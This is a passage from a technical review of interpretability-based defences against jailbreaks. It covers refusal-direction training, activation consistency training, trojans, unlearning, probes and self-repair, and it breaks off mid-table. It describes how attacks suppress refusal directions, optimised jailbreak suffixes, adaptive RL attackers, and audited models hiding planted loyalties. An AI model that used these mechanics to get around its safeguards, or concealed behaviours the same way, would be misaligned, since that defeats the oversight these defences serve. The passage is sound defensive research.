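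*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) is more damaging because its attack works through prompts. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning reached a 100% success rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench. The paper's lesson from image models is that only training that optimises perturbations inside the training loop has brought meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack the training covers. LAT meets that condition, but ReFAT meets it only partly because it updates its perturbation during training without searching for a more harmful one.

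Targeting the refusal direction therefore clearly takes less compute than LAT and blocks an attack on the direction itself. The evidence that it also protects better against adversarial prompts is weaker, and Yu and colleagues compared the two methods only on Llama-3. They also did not train a model with a random direction removed, so some of ReFAT's benefit could come from training the model to refuse under any disturbance.

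### Activation consistency training

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, also train on internal states but do not choose a direction. They start with pairs of prompts, each consisting of a plain harmful request and a jailbreak that disguises it. The wording may be completely different, but both prompts end with the same chat-template tokens, usually about six of them. Training makes the activations at these tokens match:

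$$L = \mathbb{E}\sum_{l}\sum_{t}\big\lVert h_{\text{new}}(x_{\text{jailbreak}})[l,t] - h_{\text{old}}(x_{\text{plain}})[l,t]\big\rVert^2 .$$

The sums run over every layer $l$ and every shared token $t$. The training aims to make the model start its reply in the same state as if the user had asked openly. The method does not need to train on any of the long chain of thought that reasoning models write before they answer.

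An alternative is consistency training on outputs, which teaches the model to answer a jailbreak with the reply the original model gave to the plain request, including the chain of thought. Shah and colleagues trained both versions on the same data, about 100 pairs and 100 harmless instructions for each of five reasoning models. They then tested each model on fixed jailbreaks and against another language model, newly trained by reinforcement learning to attack it. The attacker could see the replies to its earlier attempts. It had up to 40 attempts at each request and succeeded if any of them worked.

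| Model | Fixed jailbreaks: undefended / activations / outputs (%) | Newly trained attacker: undefended / activations / outputs (%) | MMLU: undefended / activations / outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 / 0.0 / 18.4 | 100 / 0 / 30 | 80.3 / 75.0 / 79.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2 / 2.4 / 51.0 | 100 / 14 / 36 | 60.9 / 57.4 / 58.8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5 / 11.2 / 14.3 | 88 / 33 / 57 | 69.6 / 66.9 / 69.2 |
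| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 / 1.0 / 0.0 | 97 / 0 / 15 | 75.9 / 70.1 / 73.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2 / 4.5 / 0.0 | 94 / 1 / 1 | 83.1 / 75.2 / 80.7 |

Training on outputs did slightly better than training on activations against fixed jailbreaks on GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4, but the differences amount to only a few replies across 98 test requests. Against the newly trained attacker, training on activations did better on four models and equally well on GPT-OSS-20B. This second test revealed a weakness in the output-trained Phi-4, which blocked every fixed jailbreak but complied with 15% of requests when the attacker could adapt.

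The attacker could have been stronger. Against the output-trained Qwen3-1.7B, it succeeded on 36% of requests, while the fixed jailbreaks succeeded on 51% with one attempt each. The attacker also had no access to gradients, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that one with such access might succeed.

The training that improved robustness also lowered MMLU scores, by 2.7 to 7.9 percentage points for training on activations and 0.4 to 2.4 for training on outputs. Shah and colleagues do not report how often the trained models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, so over-refusal may account for some of the robustness.

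The method was also much less effective against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or other data that the model processes. A newly trained attacker still succeeded on between 37% and nearly all of the test examples, depending on the model.

### An explanation found after training

Activation consistency training relies on very little understanding of the model. Shah and colleagues did not identify a feature or component that allows jailbreaks to succeed. They trained at the chat-template tokens because those were the only tokens the two prompts shared, and they applied the loss equally to every layer. Other researchers have found that these tokens matter for jailbreaks, which may help to explain why the method works, but its design does not depend on that finding. The method is not an interpretability-guided repair, because knowledge of how the model works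 did not determine what to change.

Shah and colleagues applied interpretability after training, averaging the difference between the trained and original models' activations at the shared tokens to get a direction. On Qwen3-8B, adding this direction to the original model made it refuse every jailbreak, and subtracting it from the trained model cut refusals from about 96% to 1%. Adding it at that strength also made the original model refuse 21% of harmless prompts. On Qwen3-1.7B, adding the direction also increased refusals of jailbreaks and subtracting it reduced them, but adding it made the model refuse 56% of harmless prompts. The effects were only partial on the other three models.

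When each trained model's chain of thought was replaced with one in which the original model had reasoned its way to complying, the activation-trained models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most output-trained models lost their robustness. This suggests that training on activations settles the decision to refuse before the reasoning begins.

Shah and colleagues propose that future versions train only the layers, heads or tokens on which the defence depends, which might recover some of the lost accuracy. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) gives some reason to think targeting could help. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. After ordinary fine-tuning of all its parameters, one such model gave harmless replies to 99% or 100% of prompts from three attacks. But when the researchers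 forced it to use the experts the original model had used, the rate fell by 38 to 46 points. Fine-tuning had apparently led the model to avoid the vulnerable experts without repairing them. After training that took the routing into account, the same test lowered the rate by only 4 to 6 points. Someone who can only write prompts can't force the old routing, so the difference matters for security only if some prompt can restore that routing.

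## Experiments that isolate what interpretability contributes

Many repairs, including Yu and colleagues' training against the refusal direction, lack a control that shows how much the explanation contributed. Almost any change to a model can disrupt an attack tuned on the unchanged version, and extra training on refusals tends to make a model refuse more. A well-designed experiment can separate these effects from the benefit of understanding the model.

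### A four-arm experiment

Suppose a defender has traced a jailbreak to 20 of a model's 1,024 attention heads and plans to weaken them. The experiment compares this guided repair with three alternatives.

| Arm | What the defender does | What a tie with the guided repair would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Guided repair | Weakens the 20 heads from the circuit analysis | – |
| Random heads | Weakens 20 random heads in the same layers | Any disturbance of this size works |
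| Simple statistic | Weakens the 20 heads whose output the jailbreak changes most | A cheap measurement could have replaced the circuit analysis |
| Adversarial training | Trains the model on attacked prompts with the same total compute | The defender had no need to look inside the model |

One set of random heads could be unusually good or bad, so the defender should draw several. With 19 random sets, a guided set that is no better than random has a 1 in 20 chance of coming first, so first place is significant at the 5% level. Kulkarni and Weng's random masks for image classifiers are one of the few published examples of this control.

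The simple statistic can also come from gradients. *Where to Defend?* (2026) studies adversarial training at three points in a communication system built on a transformer. For each point $j$, it calculates

$$s_j = \epsilon\,\lVert \nabla_{Z_j} L \rVert_1 ,$$

where $Z_j$ is the activations at that point. This estimates the most that an attacker could raise the loss by changing each activation by up to $\epsilon$. If the absolute values of the gradient add up to 2 and $\epsilon$ is 0.3, the estimate is 0.6. The calculation uses only clean inputs, so a defender can make it before anyone has built an attack, and without interpreting anything. A circuit analysis should lead to a better repair than a ranking by a number like this.

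A repair that ruins the model will block every attack, so the defender should also adjust the repairs so that each arm's score on a general test falls by the same amount, say one point, before comparing attack success rates. The compute budget for adversarial training should include the amount the guided arm used to find the circuit.

Tests of repairs that retrain part of a model also need to control for the number of trained parameters, because training more layers usually means training more parameters. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) reports experiments on Llama-3.1-8B that train small added matrices in either some layers (the localised version) or all of them (the full version). Control runs used larger matrices in the localised version or smaller ones in the full version to roughly match their capacities. The main differences between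 the versions largely remained.

### How many requests the experiment needs

Suppose attacks succeed on 20% of requests in the random arm and 10% in the guided arm. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the standard formula gives the number of requests per arm:

$$n = \frac{\Big[1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big]^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

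Here $p_1$ is 0.20, $p_2$ is 0.10 and $\bar p$ is their average, 0.15. The result is 199 requests per arm, so four arms with separate requests need about 800 in total. With only 100 requests per arm, the chance of detecting the difference falls to about 50%. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 20% to 15%, would take about 900 requests per arm.

Using the same requests in every arm can reduce these numbers. Some requests are easier to jailbreak than others, and pairing removes that source of variation. Let $b$ be the share of requests on which the attack succeeds only against the control, and $c$ the share on which it succeeds only against the guided repair. The number of requests is then

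$$n = \frac{\Big[1.96\sqrt{b+c} + 0.84\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2}\Big]^2}{(b-c)^2}.$$

The saving depends on how often the two arms fail on the same requests. In every row below, the attack success rates are still 20% and 10%.

| Attack succeeds in both arms (%) | Only against the control (%) | Only against the guided repair (%) | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 77 |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 108 |
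| 2 | 18 | 8 | 202 |

The last row shows what we would expect if success in one arm were unrelated to success in the other, in which case pairing saves nothing. In the middle row, pairing nearly halves the number of attacks per arm. It also lets the defender run all four arms on the same 108 requests instead of needing 796 different ones, which matters because researchers have few good collections of harmful requests.

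These figures are for one comparison, but the guided repair has to beat all three controls. If each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the chance that all three detect one could be as low as 40%. Raising each chance to about 93% guarantees an overall chance of at least 80%. That takes about 300 requests per arm without pairing, or about 160 with pairing in the middle case. Adding requests doesn't address variation between training runs, so the defender should also train several models in the adversarial training arm.

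### Predicting an attack from a known algorithm

These controls test whether the defender chose a good place to intervene. They test the explanation less directly, since a defender can find the right attention heads and still misunderstand what they do. A more direct test is to use the explanation to predict which attacks will work, and then run the attacks.

*Attacking the Representation Manifold* (2026) does this for modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Small networks trained on this task learn an algorithm that researchers understand unusually well. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) gives the mathematics. For a clock with $P$ numbers, a network can represent the number $x$ as a point on a circle,

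$$(\cos w_k x,\; \sin w_k x), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{P},$$

where $k$ is a frequency. To add the numbers $a$ and $b$, the network adds their angles, $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$, using identities such as

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta .$$

With 12 numbers and $k = 1$, each step on the clock is 30 degrees. The number 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. These angles add up to 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, the number 2. A trained network does this at several frequencies and combines the results.

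An attacker who changes the network's representation of 9 can rotate its point around the circle or move it towards or away from the centre. Rotating it by 30 degrees turns 9 into 10 and changes the answer to 3. Moving the point inwards only weakens that frequency's contribution. Changes at frequencies that the network doesn't use should have no effect. The researchers therefore predicted that efficient attacks would target the frequencies the network uses, and attacks by projected gradient descent did so. Attacks restricted to those frequencies were competitive with unrestricted ones. As predicted, how well an attack on one network worked on another also depended on how many frequencies the two shared.

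The match between attacks and frequencies is weaker evidence than it may seem. If a network ignores a frequency, its gradient there is zero, so a gradient attack will avoid that frequency even if researchers have misunderstood how the network combines the others. The transfer result comes from a harder test, because it concerns networks that the attack was not built on. *On The Geometry and Topology of Representations* finds that two architectures use the same algorithm for modular addition, although earlier researchers had argued that they learn different circuits. This gives some reason to think that knowledge of how one network works carries over to other architectures.

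The algorithm also suggests that a network would be more robust if it used more frequencies, because an attacker would have to rotate more points within the same budget. *Attacking the Representation Manifold* predicts that adversarial training makes networks use more frequencies, which would also explain why robustness takes up capacity. But adversarial training can do this without anyone understanding the algorithm. To show that understanding it helps a defender, researchers could train a network to use more frequencies without showing it any attacks, and compare it with an adversarially trained one. Nobody has a comparably complete account of what makes a chatbot refuse a request.

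### Planted trojans

Researchers can also plant a weakness in a network and test whether interpretability tools help people find it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 image classifier. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger appears. Four of the triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the network label any image "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as jaguar fur, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that made the network answer "cicada".

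Casper and colleagues planted each patch and style trojan by altering and relabelling one training image in 3,000. They planted the object trojans by only relabelling images that already contained the object. The patch and style trojans then worked on 82% to 100% of test images, and the object trojans on 31% to 43%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

One study first tested 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image on which a network's answer depends. On images that contained a trigger patch, most of the tools struggled to locate the patch better than a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network. A defender usually wouldn't have images containing the trigger, which would make the task even harder.

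Nine other tools generate or search for images that produce a given answer, so they need no examples of the trigger. Casper and colleagues showed the resulting images to 1,000 people, 100 for each tool and 100 for all nine together, and asked them to pick each trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People's average accuracy did not exceed 50% with any single tool, and none of the tools worked for the style trojans.

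The most successful tools came mainly from research on adversarial attacks. Visualising neurons inside the network helped less than visualising the output for the wrong answer. Casper and colleagues suggest that a trigger activates a pattern across many neurons, while individual neurons also respond to irrelevant things. This is discouraging for defenders who hope to find weaknesses by inspecting components one at a time.

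*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports better results from a competition the following year. One entry set a new record on the 12 trojans, although style trojans remained too hard to identify. Entrants also had to identify four secret triggers without a list of options, and two of the five entries named all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

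Both perfect entries compared the trojaned network with a clean one. One looked for concepts that affected an answer in the trojaned network but not in an ordinary ImageNet classifier. A defender can't make this comparison for a weakness that arose in normal training, because no clean copy of the network exists. Casper and colleagues also warn that trojans tend to be strong associations, so they may be much easier to find than real faults.

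*AuditBench* (2026) applies the idea to language models. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. The models do not admit to these behaviours when asked. An AI agent investigates them with different sets of tools. Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only send prompts to the model and read its replies. Models that learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations.

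These benchmarks measure whether someone can find a weakness, but not whether they can repair it. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) lists a 2023 competition in which entrants repaired poisoned image classifiers. Testing detection and repair together would be more informative, because a defender could know exactly what triggers a trojan and still not know which weights to change.

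### Does knowing the location help with the repair?

The best evidence on that question comes from research on changing facts in language models. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked it directly in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 28 layers. They added noise to the words that name a fact's subject, so that the model no longer gave the right answer. Then they restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the lost probability came back:

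$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}.$$

If the right answer has a probability of 0.9 normally, 0.1 with noise and 0.5 after restoration, the effect is 0.5. A large effect suggests that those layers carry the fact.

Next, they edited the facts with ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix in an MLP layer, the part of a transformer that processes each token separately. An edit could make the model place a university in Sweden instead of Spain. If tracing had found the right place to edit, edits should have worked better in layers with larger tracing effects. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised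 this only to 94.8%.

ROME succeeded so often that its scores left little variation for tracing to explain. Its average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so much of the variation probably comes from that one layer. Hase and colleagues also tested three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from another, so the layer that stores a fact need not be the best one to edit.

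Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, reached a more favourable conclusion about localisation. They studied how three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters recall which sport an athlete plays. Early MLP layers seem to look up the sport when the model processes the athlete's name, and later components turn that information into an answer. To find the lookup layers, Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from each layer's activations, and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly.

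They then trained the models to forget, restricting the changes to different parts of the network. The table gives the results for forgetting every basketball player. The second and third columns show how often the model still gave the right sport, so lower is better. Higher is better for MMLU, the general knowledge test.

| Part of the model trained | Original question format (%) | Multiple choice (%) | MMLU (%) |
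|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |
| All MLP layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Components from attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| Components from causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |

Attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching, seemed to work perfectly in the original question format, but not when Guo and colleagues changed the format. They argue that methods that measure effects on the output, such as attribution patching and causal tracing, tend to select the model's later components. Training those components stops the model from expressing the fact in one format but leaves it available in others.

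In a second test, Guo and colleagues took models trained to give wrong sports for selected athletes, retrained them on the correct sports for half of the athletes, and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the lost accuracy when the original edits targeted components chosen by causal tracing, and about 20% when the edits targeted the lookup layers.

The controls make the second result less impressive. Guo and colleagues note in their appendix that training the whole model, all the MLP layers or random components was "competitive" with training the lookup layers. The test therefore mainly shows that the components selected by causal tracing were a poor choice. The random-components run in the table may also have been at a disadvantage because it used the learning rate tuned for causal tracing, which could partly explain why it failed to forget even in the original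 format.

### Why the two studies disagree

Guo and colleagues confirm Hase and colleagues' finding that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, and their favourable results come from a different way of finding components. They also put more weight on a harder test. Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether an edit changed the model's answer to the prompt used for editing. Guo and colleagues found little difference between most locations on that measure, and larger differences when they changed the question format.

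The two groups also used location differently. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing a particular fact helps to choose the layer to edit for that fact, while Guo and colleagues chose one set of layers for all the athletes. Such a choice could still matter given Hase and colleagues' results, since the layer had a large effect on success in their experiments too. They recommend ignoring the tracing results and always editing an early-to-middle MLP layer, which is roughly where Guo and colleagues' lookup layers are. Guo and colleagues' study therefore lacks a control in which the repair follows this rule without any analysis of the model.

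### Facts planted in known parameters

The researchers in both of those studies had to infer where the model stored its facts. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) removed this uncertainty by choosing the location themselves. They trained language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Training on the text about each group could change only the 5% of eligible parameters randomly assigned to that group.

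Existing unlearning methods seemed to delete the details, but they mostly changed the wrong parameters, and attacks could recover the information. When Boglioni and colleagues told a simple gradient method where the details were stored, it deleted them thoroughly and resisted those attacks. This is good evidence that an accurate location can help, but the case is favourable because the design confined each group's details to known parameters, whereas ordinary training can spread a fact across the whole network.

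Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, also planted facts in known places and got a less encouraging result. Their localisation score had an AUROC of 0.981, meaning that a true location outscored a false one 98.1% of the time. But intervening where the fact was stored was the better choice for only 17 of 36 facts, about what chance would predict. One type of intervention, which trains small added matrices (LoRA), was better for 35 of the 36, so knowing where a fact was stored could hardly improve on always using LoRA.

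The best place to intervene also depended on the training objective. Qian and colleagues selected parameters separately for two unlearning objectives, and the selections had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.143. If the selections were the same size, they would share about a quarter of their parameter groups.

Qian and colleagues therefore rank each group of parameters $g$ by the predicted effect of changing it:

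$$s(g) = \frac{e_F - \max(e_R,\, e_P,\, 0)}{|e_N| + \epsilon}.$$

Here $e_F$ is the predicted forgetting, $e_R$ and $e_P$ are the predicted harm to knowledge and behaviour that the model should keep, and $e_N$ is the effect on unrelated behaviour. The constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. If $e_F = 0.6$, $e_R = 0.2$, $e_P = 0.1$ and $e_N = 0.4$, the score is about 1. With an extra step that can revise the selection during training, this method did better than others in 19 of 20 comparisons on one dataset, though several margins were close to zero.

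A defender could use the same idea against jailbreaks, choosing components by how much a planned repair is expected to reduce attack success and how much harm it is expected to do elsewhere. Calculating this score requires gradients but no understanding of what the components compute, so it would be a strong baseline for the simple-statistic arm.

However, results on facts may not carry over to jailbreaks. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes that localisation works well for unlearning facts because facts depend mainly on circuits in MLP layers, which tend to stay in place as training continues. Several studies suggest that jailbreaks instead involve attention heads. If the circuits in those heads move during a repair, the locations found in the original model could soon be out of date.

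### SAE features and linear probes

For defences that must first detect an attack, the simplest alternative to an interpretable feature is a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's activations using weights learned from labelled examples. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared probes with SAE features for recognising harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They expected the SAE features to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

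They trained both kinds of classifier on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The training prompts included four jailbreaks, and the test prompts included two others. Both sets also contained harmless tasks that quote a harmful request, such as counting its words, so the classifiers could not do well just by detecting alarming words.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A single SAE feature did much worse. Classifiers with about 20 features could fit the training prompts but were less accurate on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had expected. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap.

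Part of the problem is that SAEs lose information. Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, and the probe's AUROC on unfamiliar prompts was 0.048 lower than with the original activations. With the SAE trained on chat data, it was 0.039 lower. They also consider the possibility that harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might not help.

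The SAE did help reveal a flaw in the data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked only because the harmless set alone contained questions. Correcting this before the final comparison probably helped the linear probe too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods can find such flaws about as well, and that adding SAE classifiers to a collection of ordinary ones brought no consistent improvement.

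Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disagreed with Smith and colleagues' conclusion about SAEs. In his view, their experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and they might not, even if an SAE had found every concept perfectly. He would instead have a person examine the features and exclude those that seem irrelevant, so that the result depends on human understanding. One of the team replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that if linear probes can detect it, a large gap between their performance and that of SAEs still counts against SAEs.

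Another objection, in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, is to using the same layer for every task. A concept might correspond to a few features in one layer but not in the chosen one, which would hurt a classifier limited to a few features more than a full linear probe.

On this evidence, the linear probe is the better choice for a defender who has labelled examples and only needs to flag harmful prompts, though its near-perfect score comes from a test with only two new jailbreaks, neither designed to fool it. A probe that detects harmful prompts well also doesn't necessarily identify a good place to repair the model. In the discussion that Marks joined, another researcher reported that directions from linear probes classify well but are of little use for changing a model's behaviour, whereas the difference between two groups' average activations works for both. The refusal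 direction is such a difference and takes only a few dozen prompts to calculate, so a repair based on SAE features or circuits should have to outperform one based on that direction.

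## Why a repair may fail against new attacks

The controls in a four-arm experiment show whether an explanation led to a better repair against the attacks tested. Defenders also have to worry about untried attacks. Some may cause the same failure in a different way, or use prompts on which the network compensates for what the repair removed. Attackers can also study the repair and design attacks that avoid it, and a developer's next model may have the weakness somewhere else.

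### Several ways to switch refusal off

Defenders diagnose a weakness from the attacks they have. If all of those attacks lower the activation along the refusal direction, protecting that direction should stop them, but it may do little against an attack that prevents refusal in some other way.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for other ways by gradient descent. They wanted directions that switch refusal on and off as the usual refusal direction does. They then extended the search from single directions to cones:

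$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\}\setminus\{0\}.$$

The directions $b_i$ are at right angles to each other, and every mixture of them with non-negative weights should control refusal. With two directions, the cone is a quarter of a plane. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in the higher-dimensional cones controlled refusal poorly, though they worked better in the larger Qwen models.

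A cone doesn't prove that there are several mechanisms, because removing one direction can weaken another in later layers even if the two are at right angles. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions where removing any one leaves the others as strong as before in every layer, and they found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions at once made the model comply with more harmful requests, and removing four or more increased compliance more than removing the usual refusal direction did.

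A prompt can also suppress at least one of the independent directions. Suffixes that the researchers optimised to do this jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction inside the model. The search also favoured suffixes that made the model start its response compliantly, so they may have worked partly by suppressing the usual direction. Yu and colleagues' training method, ReFAT, removes only the usual direction, so attacking a ReFAT model through an independent one would test the method well.

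The best reply is that the different refusal directions have a lot in common. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* calculates a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests and of requests that are too vague to answer. Most pairs of these directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. Removing a direction based on one kind made Gemma 2 9B answer at most 14.1% of the harmful prompts it had refused. Removing a direction based on a mixture of all 11 kinds made it answer 81.1%. On Llama 3 8B, the figures were 39.1% for the most effective single kind and 69.5% for the mixture.

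A defender who calculates the direction from varied prompts may therefore capture most of the mechanism. But the size of the contrast is uncertain. The same paper reports that removing the direction for unsafe requests made refusals of those requests collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the low figures for single kinds of request.

### Recognising harm without refusing

A model might also fail to refuse because it doesn't recognise a request as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. The researchers calculated the harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's request, while the refusal direction comes from the chat-template tokens that follow.

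To distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". A reader pointed out that "No" is not a refusal to answer. The refusal direction might favour negative words, in which case the model would say "No" regardless of its judgement of harm. The experiment is good evidence that the directions differ, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't affect the judgement of harm.

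Jailbreaks seem to exploit this separation in different ways. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both directions in Llama-3.1-8B under three successful attacks. DAN, which gives the model a persona, lowered refusal but left harmfulness high. PAIR, which rewrites the request, lowered harmfulness but left refusal high. CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code, lowered both. A repair that only strengthens the refusal direction would restore little in the PAIR prompts.

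This seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that PAIR also moves activations against the refusal direction, and that holding the direction at its normal value stops the attack. But Chua and colleagues show their main results for a late layer, where the two directions are nearly at right angles. In the middle layers the directions are much more alike, so an attack that lowers one tends to lower the other. The two studies may therefore have measured different things and given them the same name.

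Chua and colleagues respond by training the model to activate both directions on harmful requests:

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the cosine similarities between the activations and the two directions, and $m$ is the target. If $m$ is 0.5 and a prompt scores 0.6 for harm and 0.1 for refusal, the loss is 0.4. HARC applies a similar loss to the first 32 tokens of the reply, because the models often detected harm in the text they were writing, even when they had not detected it in the request. HARC cut the average attack success rate by a factor of about 4.7 on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

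Training also made the two directions more alike. Chua and colleagues regard this as an advantage because an attack would have to suppress both. But if the directions are nearly the same, a single change can suppress both. Latent adversarial training similarly concentrated refusal in a few directions, which made it easier to remove.

The most direct test of whether attacks share a mechanism is to leave some out of training and test on those. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether a jailbreak would succeed, holding out each of the ten most successful types of attack in turn. On the held-out type, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. A model without safety training was the exception. Attacks that look different in the prompt might still converge on one mechanism later, where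 a repair could stop them all. Yu and colleagues' result supports this for four attacks.

### How networks compensate for a missing part

A repair that switches off an attention head may not remove the head's effect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that other parts of the network often replace much of it. They gave a language model with 7 billion parameters 1,209 factual prompts, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on another prompt. When they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often contributed more to the original answer. Later MLP layers, which normally reduce the leading answer's score, also reduced it less. In the middle layers, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost score.

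Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the score of the correct next token and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. They found self-repair in many late heads across several model families. It was incomplete on average and varied widely from one token to the next, and sometimes the score even rose after they removed a helpful head.

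Part of self-repair requires no backup component. Before a model calculates its final scores, it divides the activations by their overall size. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the division leaves the other components' contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the capacity to compensate is always present and ablation only releases it. On this view, a neuron that normally opposes a head has less to oppose once the head is gone.

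These results suggest that a defender who removes a head that pushes a model towards compliance may not make the model refuse. Suppose a compliant opening outscores a refusal by 1, and the head adds 2 to the compliant opening's score. Without compensation, removing the head would make refusal win by 1. If the network restores 70% of the lost score, the compliant opening loses only 0.6 and still wins by 0.4. The 70% figure comes from prompts about facts, however, and could be quite different for jailbreaks.

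Networks can also counteract something that a defender adds. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the layer before it wrote. When they doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. To see which directions it opposed, they approximated the layer's response to a small change $\Delta$ as $\lambda\Delta$, which leaves

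$$\Delta + \lambda\Delta = (1+\lambda)\Delta .$$

For many of the directions in which the earlier layer wrote most strongly, $\lambda$ was near −1, so the next layer erased the change. For others, $\lambda$ was about 0.5, so the next layer strengthened the change. The erasure may be one reason steering a model often takes very large changes to its activations. Patrawala and colleagues suggest choosing directions that the next layer doesn't correct, but did not test this.

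Most of this compensation happens while the model processes a prompt, so an ordinary test of the repaired model already includes its effect. The compensation makes a repair look weaker in that test, but does not by itself explain why a repair that passed would fail later. The variation in compensation between prompts is more worrying, because an attacker can search for prompts on which the model compensates most.

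Compensation doesn't always defeat a repair. In the reasoning models studied in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), some attention heads suppress refusal, and switching off 3% of these heads brought the rate of harmful outputs below 10%. The researchers acknowledge that self-repair limits what switching off heads can achieve. They also avoided switching off many more heads because the model might stop producing coherent text.

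### Attackers who know the defence

Published defences have a poor record against adaptive attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, reports new tests of 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks were adapted to each defence and could use a lot of computing power.

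| Type of defence | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | Over 95 |
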